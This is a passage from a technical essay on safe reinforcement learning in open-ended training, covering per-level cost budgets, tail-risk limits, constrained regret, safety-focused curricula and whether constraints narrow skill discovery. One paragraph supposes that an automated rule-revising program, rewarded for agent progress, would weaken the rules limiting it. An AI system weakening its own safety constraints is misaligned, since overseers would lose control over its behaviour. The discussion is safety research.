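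The average also depends on the mix of levels, as it did for inferred constraints. Dropping one of the harmless warehouses raises the average to 30 and adding another lowers it to 15, although the agent behaves the same way. A curriculum keeps changing the mix, so λ can rise and fall for reasons unrelated to what the agent has learned.

### Levels where no policy is safe

Now suppose a generator places the robot in the middle of a danger zone so large that driving out takes 30 steps, at a cost of 1 per step. Every policy costs at least 30, including standing still, so no policy can meet a budget of 25. If the robot trains only in this level with a learning rate of 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.05 after every batch. After 1,000 batches, each unsafe step is penalized by at least 50 units of reward, and the task reward has almost no influence on what the robot learns.

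This level is easy to confuse with a less extreme one, where every route to the goal costs 30 but the robot can wait at the start at no cost. The less extreme level does have acceptable policies. The robot can wait in every episode, or it can take a route in five episodes out of six and wait in the sixth, which costs exactly 25 on average. The designer probably didn't want either policy.

Averaging costs across levels hides impossible levels as well as harmful ones. If three levels have costs of 0, 0 and 30, the average is 10, and the training statistics wouldn't show that one of them can't be completed safely. A separate limit for each level would expose the impossible one, but the training problem would then have no solution, because no policy could meet every limit.

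### A separate budget for each level

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, give every task its own budget d_θ and apply it to every episode. An episode's reward counts only if its cost stays within the budget:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d_\theta\Big]\Big].$$

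The last factor is 1 when the episode is within budget and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. A safe episode can no longer make up for a harmful one. However, an episode slightly over budget scores zero, just as a catastrophic one does, so the robot has no incentive to limit the damage once it has gone over budget.

Strict budgets also slow learning, because an untrained agent almost never gets any reward. In one test, the agent descends a binary tree 12 levels deep, and only the leftmost of the 4,096 endpoints is within budget, so an agent that chooses at random reaches it once in 4,096 attempts on average. Tzannetos and colleagues therefore loosen the budget until the current policy succeeds in about half of its attempts, and tighten it again as the policy improves. They prove that the number of attempts needed then grows with the cube of the tree's depth instead of exponentially.

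The method also worked on grids with lava and a budget of zero, and on a language model solving arithmetic problems under a token limit. On one laptop, the model trained with a gradually tightened limit answered correctly within the limit 74% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained under the final limit from the start. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2023) had already found that a curriculum of constraints gave higher returns at deployment than training only under the strict ones. Loosening a limit on collisions means more collisions during training, so this approach suits simulators better than real robots.

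Someone still has to choose thousands of budgets. Tzannetos and colleagues set token limits as a percentage of the original model's answer length, and SafeVLA set its budgets as a percentage of an earlier method's cost. A generator could do something similar by first training an agent only to minimise cost. If the lowest cost the agent can reach in level θ is m_θ, the budget could be m_θ plus a small allowance. In the danger zone, that would give a budget slightly above 30. But this rule makes every level acceptable by definition, however dangerous, so the designer also needs to set a maximum m_θ. The generator would discard any level above that maximum or send it to a person.

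### Limits on the worst cases

A designer can apply one budget to the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half, instead of choosing thousands of budgets. This average is called conditional value-at-risk. For the three warehouses with costs of 0, 0 and 60, the average over the worst half is 40, which exceeds the budget of 25.

The share of worst episodes to average over must be small enough to reveal the hazard. Suppose 1% of levels cost 1,000 each and the rest cost nothing. The average cost is 10 over all levels and 20 over the worst half, so both are within the budget. The average over the worst 5% is 200, which exceeds it. But only one episode in 20 contributes to that average, so estimating it well takes far more episodes.

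A tail limit tolerates impossible levels better than a limit on the single worst level does. Suppose 1% of levels cost 30 whatever the robot does and the rest cost nothing. The average over the worst 5% is then only 6, which is well within a limit of 25, but applying that limit to the worst level would make the problem unsolvable. A tail limit seems the better default for a generator that occasionally produces an impossible level.

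Limiting the average cost of the worst cases may reduce performance. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compared methods on four small navigation tasks, including an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. That algorithm never safely reached the best permitted position, while an ordinary Lagrangian method reached it in some runs of the easiest task. This is weak evidence because each method had only three runs, and it concerns bad episodes within one environment rather than bad levels within a mix.

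### A budget of zero

A budget of zero avoids the averaging problem. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the cost is zero in every episode of every level. Kim and colleagues use a zero budget when they infer one constraint from many tasks, and Koprulu and colleagues use a zero budget in all their experiments.

A zero budget leaves no room for mistakes in the cost function. If a learned cost wrongly penalises driving past heaters, a robot with a budget of 25 can still pass them sometimes, while a robot with a budget of zero has to find another way or give up. In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier λ never falls under a zero budget, because cost can't go below zero, and an occasional unavoidable scrape keeps pushing it up. Even so, agents may keep violating the budget, as they did in the AutoCost experiments. Zero is a reasonable limit for striking a person, provided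 it can be met on every level, but not for noise or wear.

### Giving the agent its budget at run time

A designer who doesn't know the right budget before training can make it an input to the policy. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that adapt to a new level without changing their network weights. Its agent, SCARED, receives its remaining budget, which starts at d and falls with every cost it incurs. It also receives a record of its earlier episodes in the level, including rewards and costs, which it uses to infer where the goal and the obstacles are.

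During training, each new environment comes with a randomly chosen budget, and the agent plays a series of K episodes there. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C_k]-d,\;0\big),$$

where G_k and C_k are the total reward and cost of episode k. In the ordinary Lagrangian method, a cheap episode offsets an expensive one. Here it doesn't, because an episode below budget contributes zero. The multiplier λ rises or falls according to the most expensive episode. A designer could treat levels the same way by summing over levels instead of episodes.

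In the simplest test, the agent crossed a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles and could see only its own position. Most obstacles and goals were near the centre in training levels and near the edge in test levels. Similar tests used a simulated point robot and car, and others required two walking robots to keep to unfamiliar speeds. Moeini and colleagues tried 100 budgets in each setting, from 1 to 10 in the grid, 10 to 50 for the point robot and car, and 0 to 5 for the walkers.

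As the record grew, SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost. Larger budgets led to higher returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The other methods, including two that updated their weights in each new level, didn't adjust to the budget this way. With SCARED, a designer can try many budgets on one trained agent and compare the returns, whereas Tomilin and colleagues had to train separate agents for each budget.

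The layouts were new to the agent, but the budgets for the grid, point robot and car were within the range used in training. The published curves average over levels, so we can't tell from them whether the few violations came from the same levels. The theory assumes that some policy meets the budget, so it doesn't cover what the agent would do with a budget of 25 in a level that costs at least 30. SCARED identifies obstacles by the costs of hitting them, so it can't learn to avoid a hazard that has no cost. Moeini and colleagues warn that risk remains in environments with unmodelled hazards.

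### Regret within a budget

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, even if that policy burns down the warehouse. A version for constrained levels compares it only with policies that meet the budget:

$$\text{regret}_d(\theta)=\max_{\pi':\,J_c^\theta(\pi')\le d_\theta} J_r^\theta(\pi') \;-\; J_r^\theta(\pi).$$

The best permitted return in a single level is defined only if each level has its own budget. When the budget is averaged across levels, the cost an agent may incur in one level depends on the cost it incurs in the others.

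Suppose the best policy within budget clears 8 crates. An agent that clears 6 has a regret of 2. An agent that exceeds the budget by setting some crates on fire, and clears 10, has a regret of −2. A curriculum that prioritizes high regret would then rank the level last and stop training on it, even though this is where the agent most needs to unlearn its behavior. If no policy meets the budget, regret is undefined because there are no policies to take the maximum over.

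One repair is to add a term for overspending:

$$\text{score}(\theta)=\max\big(\text{regret}_d(\theta),0\big)+\mu\,\max\big(J_c^\theta(\pi)-\max(d_\theta,m_\theta),\,0\big).$$

As before, m_θ is the lowest achievable cost, and μ sets the weight on excess cost. In a level without an acceptable policy, the first term is zero. In the danger zone with a budget of 25 and a minimum cost of 30, an agent that costs 60 has an excess of 30 and can still improve. Once its cost falls to 30, the excess is zero and the curriculum can move to other levels. Without m_θ, the excess would never fall below 5, and the curriculum would keep returning to a level where the agent can't improve.

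The best return achievable within the budget is hard to estimate. The common estimate is based on the highest return seen in a level, regardless of cost. Keeping only the returns of episodes within budget would help, but lucky episodes can still make the estimate too high. If a risky shortcut has a cost of 100 in half of its episodes and zero in the rest, the zero-cost episodes count as within budget, even though the shortcut's average cost is 50. PAIRED has a related problem because it measures regret against a second agent. If the budget applies only to the agent in training, the generator learns to build levels where exceeding the budget leads to a higher return.

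*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises regret for selecting levels that are too hard for the agent to learn from. It scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. This score was developed for training with rewards alone. If it were applied to a Lagrangian update, it would reflect what the agent learns about cost as well as reward, and it wouldn't require knowing the best permitted return.

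### Curricula built for safety

The first research on safe curricula varied the agent's supervision rather than its levels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta et al., 2020) introduced CISR, in which an automatic teacher rescues a student whenever it enters a dangerous state. The teacher has a fixed set of interventions and learns from earlier students when to switch between them. Each student has one limit on rescues and another on failures. If the two limits add up to no more than the original budget, any policy that meets both also meets that budget without the teacher.

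In a simulated moon landing, students trained with CISR failed an average of 1.6 times during training, while students without a teacher failed 1,228.8 times. Their final returns were almost equal, at 233.8 and 236.3. But CISR's final policies were no safer, failing in 10.5% of test landings, compared with 7.9% for students trained without a teacher. CISR also needs someone to specify the dangerous states in advance, and Turchetta and colleagues consider only problems where some policy can meet the constraint. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, later built curricula that don't need earlier students.

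Koprulu and colleagues' method, SCG, uses both cost and reward to choose levels. In their maze, a robot has to reach goals on the far side of a hazardous area. CURROT, an established curriculum method that uses only reward, moved the goals gradually from the start towards their final positions, straight through the hazards. The robot could then either drive in or stay out and fail. SCG starts with the levels where the robot incurs the least cost, then favours levels where it earns a high reward, and finally moves towards the target levels while requiring low cost and high reward. In the maze, SCG moved the goals around the hazards.

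Across the maze and two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SCG's final policies had zero cost and the highest median success rate. Of the methods that achieved both, SCG had the lowest excess cost during training. Prioritized Level Replay, the regret-based method, performed worse. Because the budget was an average, which could easily hide failures in individual levels, Koprulu and colleagues also checked the target levels one by one. The policies were safe and successful in all of them except for some goals just beyond the hazards in one task.

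In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) choose training situations by how uncertain their safety is. They make a strict and a loose estimate of the region where the current policy is safe, and a neural network generates new states between the two boundaries. Training on these states narrowed the gap between the estimates much more effectively than random disturbances or random exploration. The method assumes that every original starting state is safe, which rules out levels that begin inside a danger zone.

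### Why high regret may point to missing costs

All of these curricula depend on an accurate cost function. If it misses a hazard, every policy that is within budget under the true cost is still within budget under the recorded cost, and so are some harmful policies. The best permitted return in that level and the agent's regret therefore either stay the same or rise. A cost that is too high has the opposite effect, and the curriculum tends to train too little on that level.

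Constrained regret may even increase the share of training levels with these mistakes. Ordinary regret favours levels with tempting shortcuts, like the wall of heaters in the warehouse, whether or not the shortcuts have a cost. Constrained regret removes the levels where the cost function correctly forbids the shortcut and leaves those where it doesn't. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 generated levels have a missing cost, and the curriculum replays the 50 levels with the highest regret. If those 50 include all 20, levels with a missing cost make up 40% of the replayed levels, up from 2% of the generated ones.

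This is an argument rather than an experimental result. In the nearest evidence, Koprulu and colleagues found that a curriculum that ignores cost can lead an agent into hazards, but the cost function in their experiments was correct. Their safety-first method could have a similar weakness, since a level with a fire that the cost function omits looks like one of the safest. The effect also depends on how a curriculum estimates regret. An estimator based on the highest return seen so far can't detect a shortcut until the agent has stumbled on it.

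The same tendency could help a designer find the missing costs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that repeatedly alters situations in a football game and keeps those with higher regret, producing a varied collection that exposes an agent's weaknesses. A designer could similarly review high-regret warehouse levels and check whether anything harmful happened in the best-scoring episodes. The review would have to happen during training, because once the agent has learned the harmful shortcut, the level's regret falls and it drops off the list.

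## Do fixed constraints narrow what open-ended training discovers?

Even if the cost function covers every hazard and the budget suits every level, a constraint can still keep an agent from learning some skills. A robot that never bumps into crates, for example, may never learn the skills that begin with bumping into them. On a single task, the designer would notice a low reward, but open-ended training has no fixed list of skills the agent should end up with, so the designer has no way to see that one is missing.

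### The stepping-stone argument

The argument that constraints narrow discovery comes from evolutionary computation, which improves designs by copying and varying them. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that scoring designs by their progress towards a goal can lead the search into a dead end. Suppose a robot in a maze is scored by its straight-line distance to the exit. The search will favour robots that stop at the wall nearest the exit, even if the way out starts in the opposite direction. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and favours robots that behave differently from earlier ones.

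Stanley and Lehman later developed this into a general claim about discovery in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that ambitious results depend on intermediate discoveries, or stepping stones, that often look nothing like the result, so people can't identify them beforehand. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) cites POET as an empirical example. By moving walkers from one obstacle course to another, POET produced agents that could cross courses too hard to learn by training on them directly.

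Nobody can count the stepping stones a rule removes without being able to identify them. A designer who forbids hard contact with crates knows what breakage the rule prevents, but not which later skills depend on that contact.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, connect this argument to safety. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and restricts what they share, which seems likely to slow progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

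Ecoffet and colleagues also stress how indirectly a designer influences an open-ended search. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. Interventions in such systems can go badly wrong. Cane toads released in Australia to control a pest had no effect on it and caused ecological havoc. But some interventions work well, as when breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations by choosing which animals could reproduce. They conclude that the existing evidence doesn't show whether control and creativity can be reconciled.

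### The case for constraining anyway

Hughes and colleagues see open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, and hope that methods for safe exploration and limiting side effects will apply to it. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safety method may depend on how the system works.

They also answer the worry about creativity. An undirected search can waste effort on obscure theorems or useless proteins, and a mechanism that steers it away from harm might also steer it towards things people want. They acknowledge, however, that steering a search effectively while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

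Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, accept that rules cut off part of the search space. They reply that the system can still explore the rest freely, "thus retaining its open-endedness". Whether this is true depends on what the rest contains. Both groups use a definition in which an observer tries to predict what the system will produce next. The system is novel if

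$$\forall t,\;\forall T>t,\;\exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(t,T')\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(t,T)\big],$$

where ℓ(t,T) is the observer's error in predicting the product at time T after seeing everything up to time t. In other words, something harder to predict is always still to come. The system must also be learnable, which means that seeing more of its products improves the predictions. A rule against burning crates could leave endless new warehouse problems, and the condition would still hold. But if everything new lay beyond a forbidden step, the agent would use up what was left, and the observer would eventually be able to predict all of it.

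Existing systems run out of novelty even without safety rules. Hughes and colleagues note that the agent trained in the second version of XLand produced less and less novelty after about a month, because its task space and network size were limited. POET will stop producing novelty once its agents can cross every terrain its generator can build. A safety rule therefore narrows discovery only if it excludes something the agent would have found before reaching these other limits.

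Sheth and colleagues also propose that a system can have any two of safety, novelty and speed, but not all three. They offer no experiment to support this, but the idea is useful because it suggests that a constrained search might find the same things more slowly.

Their main remedy is to let the constraints adapt, since rules written early in training may become outdated as the agent gains skills and its environment changes. One proposal limits how far new behaviour may depart from behaviour known to be safe. Another limits the complexity of new products and adjusts that limit during training. They also suggest writing general principles that a language model can reinterpret in new situations, alongside a few rules the system must never break.

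Adapting a constraint can mean changing the budget or changing the definition of harm. Tzannetos and colleagues' curriculum changed only the budget. The definition has to change when, for example, the generator adds forklifts, but automating that change is riskier than automating changes to the budget. A program that revises the rules and is rewarded for the agent's progress has an incentive to weaken any rule that limits that progress. A designer can reduce this risk by having people approve the revisions or by scoring the program only on harm.

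### Harder problems or different ones?

In the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, Rohin Shah comments on Ecoffet and colleagues' paper and doubts that open-ended search needs a separate kind of safety research. He expects the work to be much like that for powerful agents trained by ordinary deep RL, with the same problems but different levels of difficulty. Sheth and colleagues disagree in the 2026 conference version of *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, where they describe challenges that "differ qualitatively" from those of static or task-bounded models and that existing safety frameworks alone are unlikely to solve.

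Shah's view fits most of the evidence on cost functions. Even when there is only one task, written rules omit hazards, cost models fail on unfamiliar behaviour, and inferred constraints include the robot's braking distance. With a generator, the same failures happen more often and are harder to find.

Designers' usual way of measuring how much a constraint reduces reward is harder to carry over to open-ended training. With one task, they can train one agent with the constraint and another without it, then compare the rewards. In open-ended training, the two agents would end up with different levels and different skills, so their rewards wouldn't be comparable. Testing both agents on a shared set of levels would solve much of this problem, which suggests that even here, open-ended training only makes the measurement more difficult.

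### What a constraint can do on one task

On a fixed task, a constraint can't raise the best achievable reward. If Π is the set of all policies and Π_C is the set of permitted ones, then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C} J_r(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J_r(\pi),$$

because every permitted policy was also available without the constraint. But training rarely finds the best policy, and a constraint can move the result in either direction. It may keep the agent from wasting time on useless behaviour, or block the easiest way to learn a policy that is itself permitted. Some penalties for side effects even raised the task reward in SafeLife.

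Safety Gym's scores show how large the loss can be. Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with constrained versions that use a Lagrangian penalty, and also tested CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 constrained environments, with PPO's scores set to 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
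| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

With the penalty, PPO kept 24% of its unconstrained return and nearly eliminated its overspending, which scored 0.026 on a scale where 1 is ordinary PPO's overspending in the same environment. It kept less of that return in more crowded environments, with 35.4% in the middle grade and 12.6% in the hardest.

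Some of the lost return was available only by breaking the rules, while the rest was available within them but the algorithm failed to find it. We can't separate these two losses using Ray and colleagues' scores, because nobody calculated the highest return possible within the rules. The loss from the algorithm's failure must be substantial, however, since with the penalty and under the same constraint, TRPO earned over a third more than PPO and exceeded the limit by less.

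The results for Doggo, the four-legged robot, look most like a missing stepping stone. Ordinary PPO learned to move it and earn high returns. With the Lagrangian penalty, PPO's normalised return was 0.0 and TRPO's was 0.054, even though Doggo was trained for ten times as many steps as the other robots. On the simple point robot, which doesn't have to learn to walk, constrained PPO scored 0.348 and constrained TRPO scored 0.565.

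One possible explanation is that a four-legged robot has to stumble before it can walk, and the penalty for stumbling into danger zones may teach it to keep still first, although walking is harmless. A researcher could test this by training Doggo in the easiest grade, then adding the danger zones and the constraint once it can walk. If its return stayed near zero, the explanation would be wrong.

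Ray and colleagues used three random seeds per environment and warn that their hand-tuned settings may not show each algorithm at its best. More importantly for open-ended training, each Safety Gym environment has only one task, and no later task builds on the skills it teaches. The scores show that a constraint can greatly reduce achievement on a task, but not whether it prevents later discoveries.

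### A small graph of skills

Suppose a warehouse robot can learn five skills. Each row of the table gives the training time the robot needs to learn a new skill, starting from one it already has.

| Skill the robot has | Skill it can learn next | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Bumping into crates | 10 hours |
| Bumping into crates | Pushing crates gently | 10 hours |
| Driving | Pulling crates with a hook | 40 hours |
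| Pulling crates with a hook | Pushing crates gently | 20 hours |
| Pushing crates gently | Clearing a blocked doorway | 10 hours |

Without a constraint, a robot that can drive learns to clear the doorway in 30 hours by first learning to bump crates. If the designer forbids bumping because it damages the crates, a robot without a hook can never learn to clear the doorway, even though clearing it harms nothing. A robot with a hook can still learn by a longer route, which takes 70 hours.

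If training stops after 50 hours, neither robot can clear the doorway, so a short experiment can't show whether a skill is lost or only delayed. The delay matches the trade-off that Sheth and colleagues describe, since the robot with the hook keeps safety and novelty by giving up speed.

In graph theory, a step dominates a later skill if every route from the start to that skill passes through it. Forbidding a step makes exactly the skills it dominates unreachable. Bumping dominates clearing the doorway for the robot without a hook, but not for the robot with one. This assumes a budget of zero. With a larger budget, the robot could bump a few crates per episode, which might be enough to learn from.

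Long chains of skills are more fragile. Suppose a skill has k separate routes, each with L steps, and a constraint forbids each step independently with probability q. The probability that it blocks every route is

$$P_{\text{lost}}=\Big(1-(1-q)^{L}\Big)^{k}.$$

With q = 5% and ten steps per route, the constraint blocks a single route 40% of the time but five routes at once only 1% of the time. With 50 steps per route, it blocks all five 67% of the time. The stepping-stone argument is therefore strongest when discoveries need many steps and have few alternative routes. Overcautious constraints, such as those inferred from too few demonstrations, increase q and so block more routes.

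The formula is only a rough guide because rules don't forbid steps at random. A rule against fire removes many related steps but leaves most other routes intact, so it may narrow discovery less than the formula predicts. Real routes also share steps, so one rule can block several at once. POET suggests that open-ended training may have more routes than ordinary training, since an agent stuck on one course can make progress by training on another. But it also shows that the direct route often fails, so the indirect routes have to remain available.

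### Constraining behaviour, levels or survivors

A constraint on the robot's behaviour during training penalises each bump as it happens. This prevents damage, which is essential if the robot trains in a real warehouse, but it also stops bumping from serving as a stepping stone to other behaviours.

A constraint on the generator changes the robot's surroundings without restricting its actions. The generator could exclude levels with fragile crates, or make the crates out of foam until the robot has learned to push them gently. The robot could then practise bumping into things without breaking them. But nothing in this training would teach it that some crates are fragile, so the designer would have to add fragile crates later and train the robot further.

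A constraint on which agents survive allows the bumping but removes the agents that do it. Its effect depends on when it is applied. If training removes an agent at its first bump, no descendant of that agent can learn to push gently. If the designer checks only the final agents, bumping can still serve as a stepping stone, as long as the finished robot no longer does it. The late check is suitable only for simulators, because it doesn't limit harm during training.

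### Evidence from constrained novelty search

Experiments with novelty search provide some evidence that a fixed constraint can improve a search by removing useless novelty. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which gives a score of zero to any design that fails a basic requirement. *Constrained Novelty Search*, by Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, recounts that this method did better than ordinary novelty search in mazes without outer walls, where the ordinary version spent time exploring outside the maze.

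The method is weaker when few designs meet the requirement. If none of the starting designs meets it, they all score zero and the search is random until it finds one that does. Lehman and Stanley suggested adding a known acceptable design at the start. Even then, the search may be confined to a small group of acceptable designs, because the intermediate designs that would lead to other groups all score zero.

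Liapis and colleagues measured this effect on maps for strategy games. A map was playable if open paths connected every base to all the other bases and resources. The search favoured maps that differed from their 20 closest neighbours, measured by the share of squares that didn't match. The researchers ran each method 50 times, with 100 maps and 100 generations per run.

The methods handled unplayable maps differently. Ordinary novelty search treated them like any other map, and the minimal-criteria method discarded them. The other two methods kept them in a separate population, where one favored novel maps and the other favored maps that were closer to playable. Any playable offspring then moved to the main population. The table gives results for searches that mainly combined parts of two parent maps.

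| Map size | Treatment of unplayable maps | Runs that found a playable map | Variety of the playable maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Treated like any other map | 50 | 0.523 |
| Small | Discarded | 50 | 0.402 |
| Small | Kept apart, selected for novelty | 50 | 0.523 |
| Small | Kept apart, guided towards playability | 50 | 0.467 |
| Medium | Treated like any other map | 50 | 0.192 |
| Medium | Discarded | 43 | 0.299 |
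| Medium | Kept apart, selected for novelty | 50 | 0.481 |
| Medium | Kept apart, guided towards playability | 50 | 0.418 |
| Large | Treated like any other map | 34 | 0.000 |
| Large | Discarded | 7 | 0.176 |
| Large | Kept apart, selected for novelty | 30 | 0.293 |
| Large | Kept apart, guided towards playability | 50 | 0.361 |

For small maps, discarding unplayable ones reduced variety by 23% compared with ordinary novelty search. Keeping the unplayable maps separate from the playable ones and selecting them for novelty avoided this loss and produced over three times as many playable maps as ordinary novelty search. All the methods used the same definition of a playable map, so the loss came from discarding the unplayable ones.

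Playable maps were much rarer at larger sizes. Out of a million random maps, 30,000 small ones, 852 medium ones and 10 large ones were playable. Ordinary novelty search ended with an average of 1.2 playable medium maps, so its low variety score mostly reflects how few it found. On large maps, the search that discarded failures found a playable map in 7 of 50 runs, while the search that guided failures towards playability found one in every run.

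The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers created new maps by altering single parents instead of combining two. On medium maps, the method that discarded failures then scored 0.567 for variety, compared with 0.577 and 0.572 for the methods that kept them, and all the methods found playable large maps in every run. So how much a constraint narrows a search depends on both the constraint and how the search creates new candidates.

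Other studies show that a search can satisfy strict requirements and still produce variety. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and maze-solving agents together, with a minimum requirement for reproduction and no overall goal. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful agents. Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety constraints to this method. In the game *Angry Birds*, players launch birds at structures to knock them down. *Generating Angry Birds Like Levels with Domino Effects* (2020) used constrained novelty search to make levels that one shot can complete through a chain reaction. The levels were stable and used a more varied mix of blocks than levels from the same researchers' earlier generator. Because this comparison was between two generators, it doesn't measure the constraint's effect on variety.

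Unplayable maps harm nobody, so a program can keep thousands of them as material for better maps. Keeping agents that start fires is just as harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in a building. Maps also don't learn, so these experiments, though good evidence about which designs to keep, are much weaker evidence about penalising an agent's behaviour while it learns.

### The benchmarks that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed

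Ecoffet and colleagues suggest several tests that address the disputed question more directly. One, which they call selective discovery, uses an algorithm that divides possible solutions into niches and keeps the best solution in each. The researcher gives it lists of desirable and undesirable niches. The search must find excellent solutions for every desirable niche without finding a high-scoring solution for any undesirable one. In a warehouse, for example, the desirable niches might be different ways to move crates, and the undesirable ones different ways to burn them.

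In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many different robot policies as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. A search with no information about walls can't identify which untested policies will crash, so it needs a safe starting policy and some way to predict the effects of small changes. A researcher could measure how much this constraint reduces discovery by comparing the number of policies found with the number of non-crashing policies an unrestricted search finds in the same number of trials.

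They also propose training walkers with POET in one simulator and testing them in another with different physical constants or a more realistic physics engine. This test measures robustness, but researchers could also use it to see whether constrained training produces agents that adapt to fewer changes.

Selective discovery and the crash test both rely on an existing list of bad outcomes, so neither would reveal a missing cost. This helps when asking whether fixed constraints narrow discovery, because it separates the effect of a correct constraint from that of an incomplete one.

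Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest running a search for a while, copying its state, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. The differences between the copies show how much of the outcome is due to chance. Any experiment on constraints needs this comparison, since two unconstrained runs may discover different skills by chance alone.

### An experiment that could settle the question

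A researcher could start with a warehouse generator whose written costs cover every hazard the simulator can produce. After training one agent for a billion steps, the researcher would make 30 copies of the agent and its curriculum. All 30 would continue training with the same rule for choosing levels. Ten would have no constraint, ten would have a fixed budget, and ten would have a budget that starts loose and tightens to the same value as the fixed budget.

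After five billion more steps, every agent would train briefly under the fixed budget. Without this step, the unconstrained agents would fail a safety test even if they had learned more useful skills, because they have had no reason to be careful. If these agents adapt quickly and then solve levels that the fixed-budget agents can't, while staying within the budget, the forbidden behaviour was probably a stepping stone.

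The test levels should come from all 30 runs and from random generation, since levels from only one group would favour that group's agents. A level would count as solved only if the agent completed it within the final budget. The main result would be the number of different levels each group solved, counting minor variations of a layout as one level. The researcher would also report each group's cost rate during training.

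Some of the test levels should have a known answer. For example, the robot could have access to a hook in half of the warehouses with blocked doorways. If forbidding bumps made no difference in the other half, either bumping was not a necessary step or the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect the loss.

The researcher should also test copies of the agents every billion steps. If the constraint only makes agents take a longer route to the same skills, the fixed-budget group should fall behind and then catch up. If it removes skills that later skills depend on, the gap should widen as training continues. If the adapting group kept pace with the unconstrained group while the fixed-budget group fell behind, that would support Sheth and colleagues' proposal. If both constrained groups fell equally far behind, loosening the budget early would not be enough.

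Thirty runs of five billion steps each would take about 65 hours one after another at the speed of CRAX's 13-minute training run, plus the time needed to generate and choose levels. At first, the result would apply only to that one generator. Repeating the experiment with more tools for the robot, and so more routes to each skill, would test whether the loss shrinks as expected from the skill graph.
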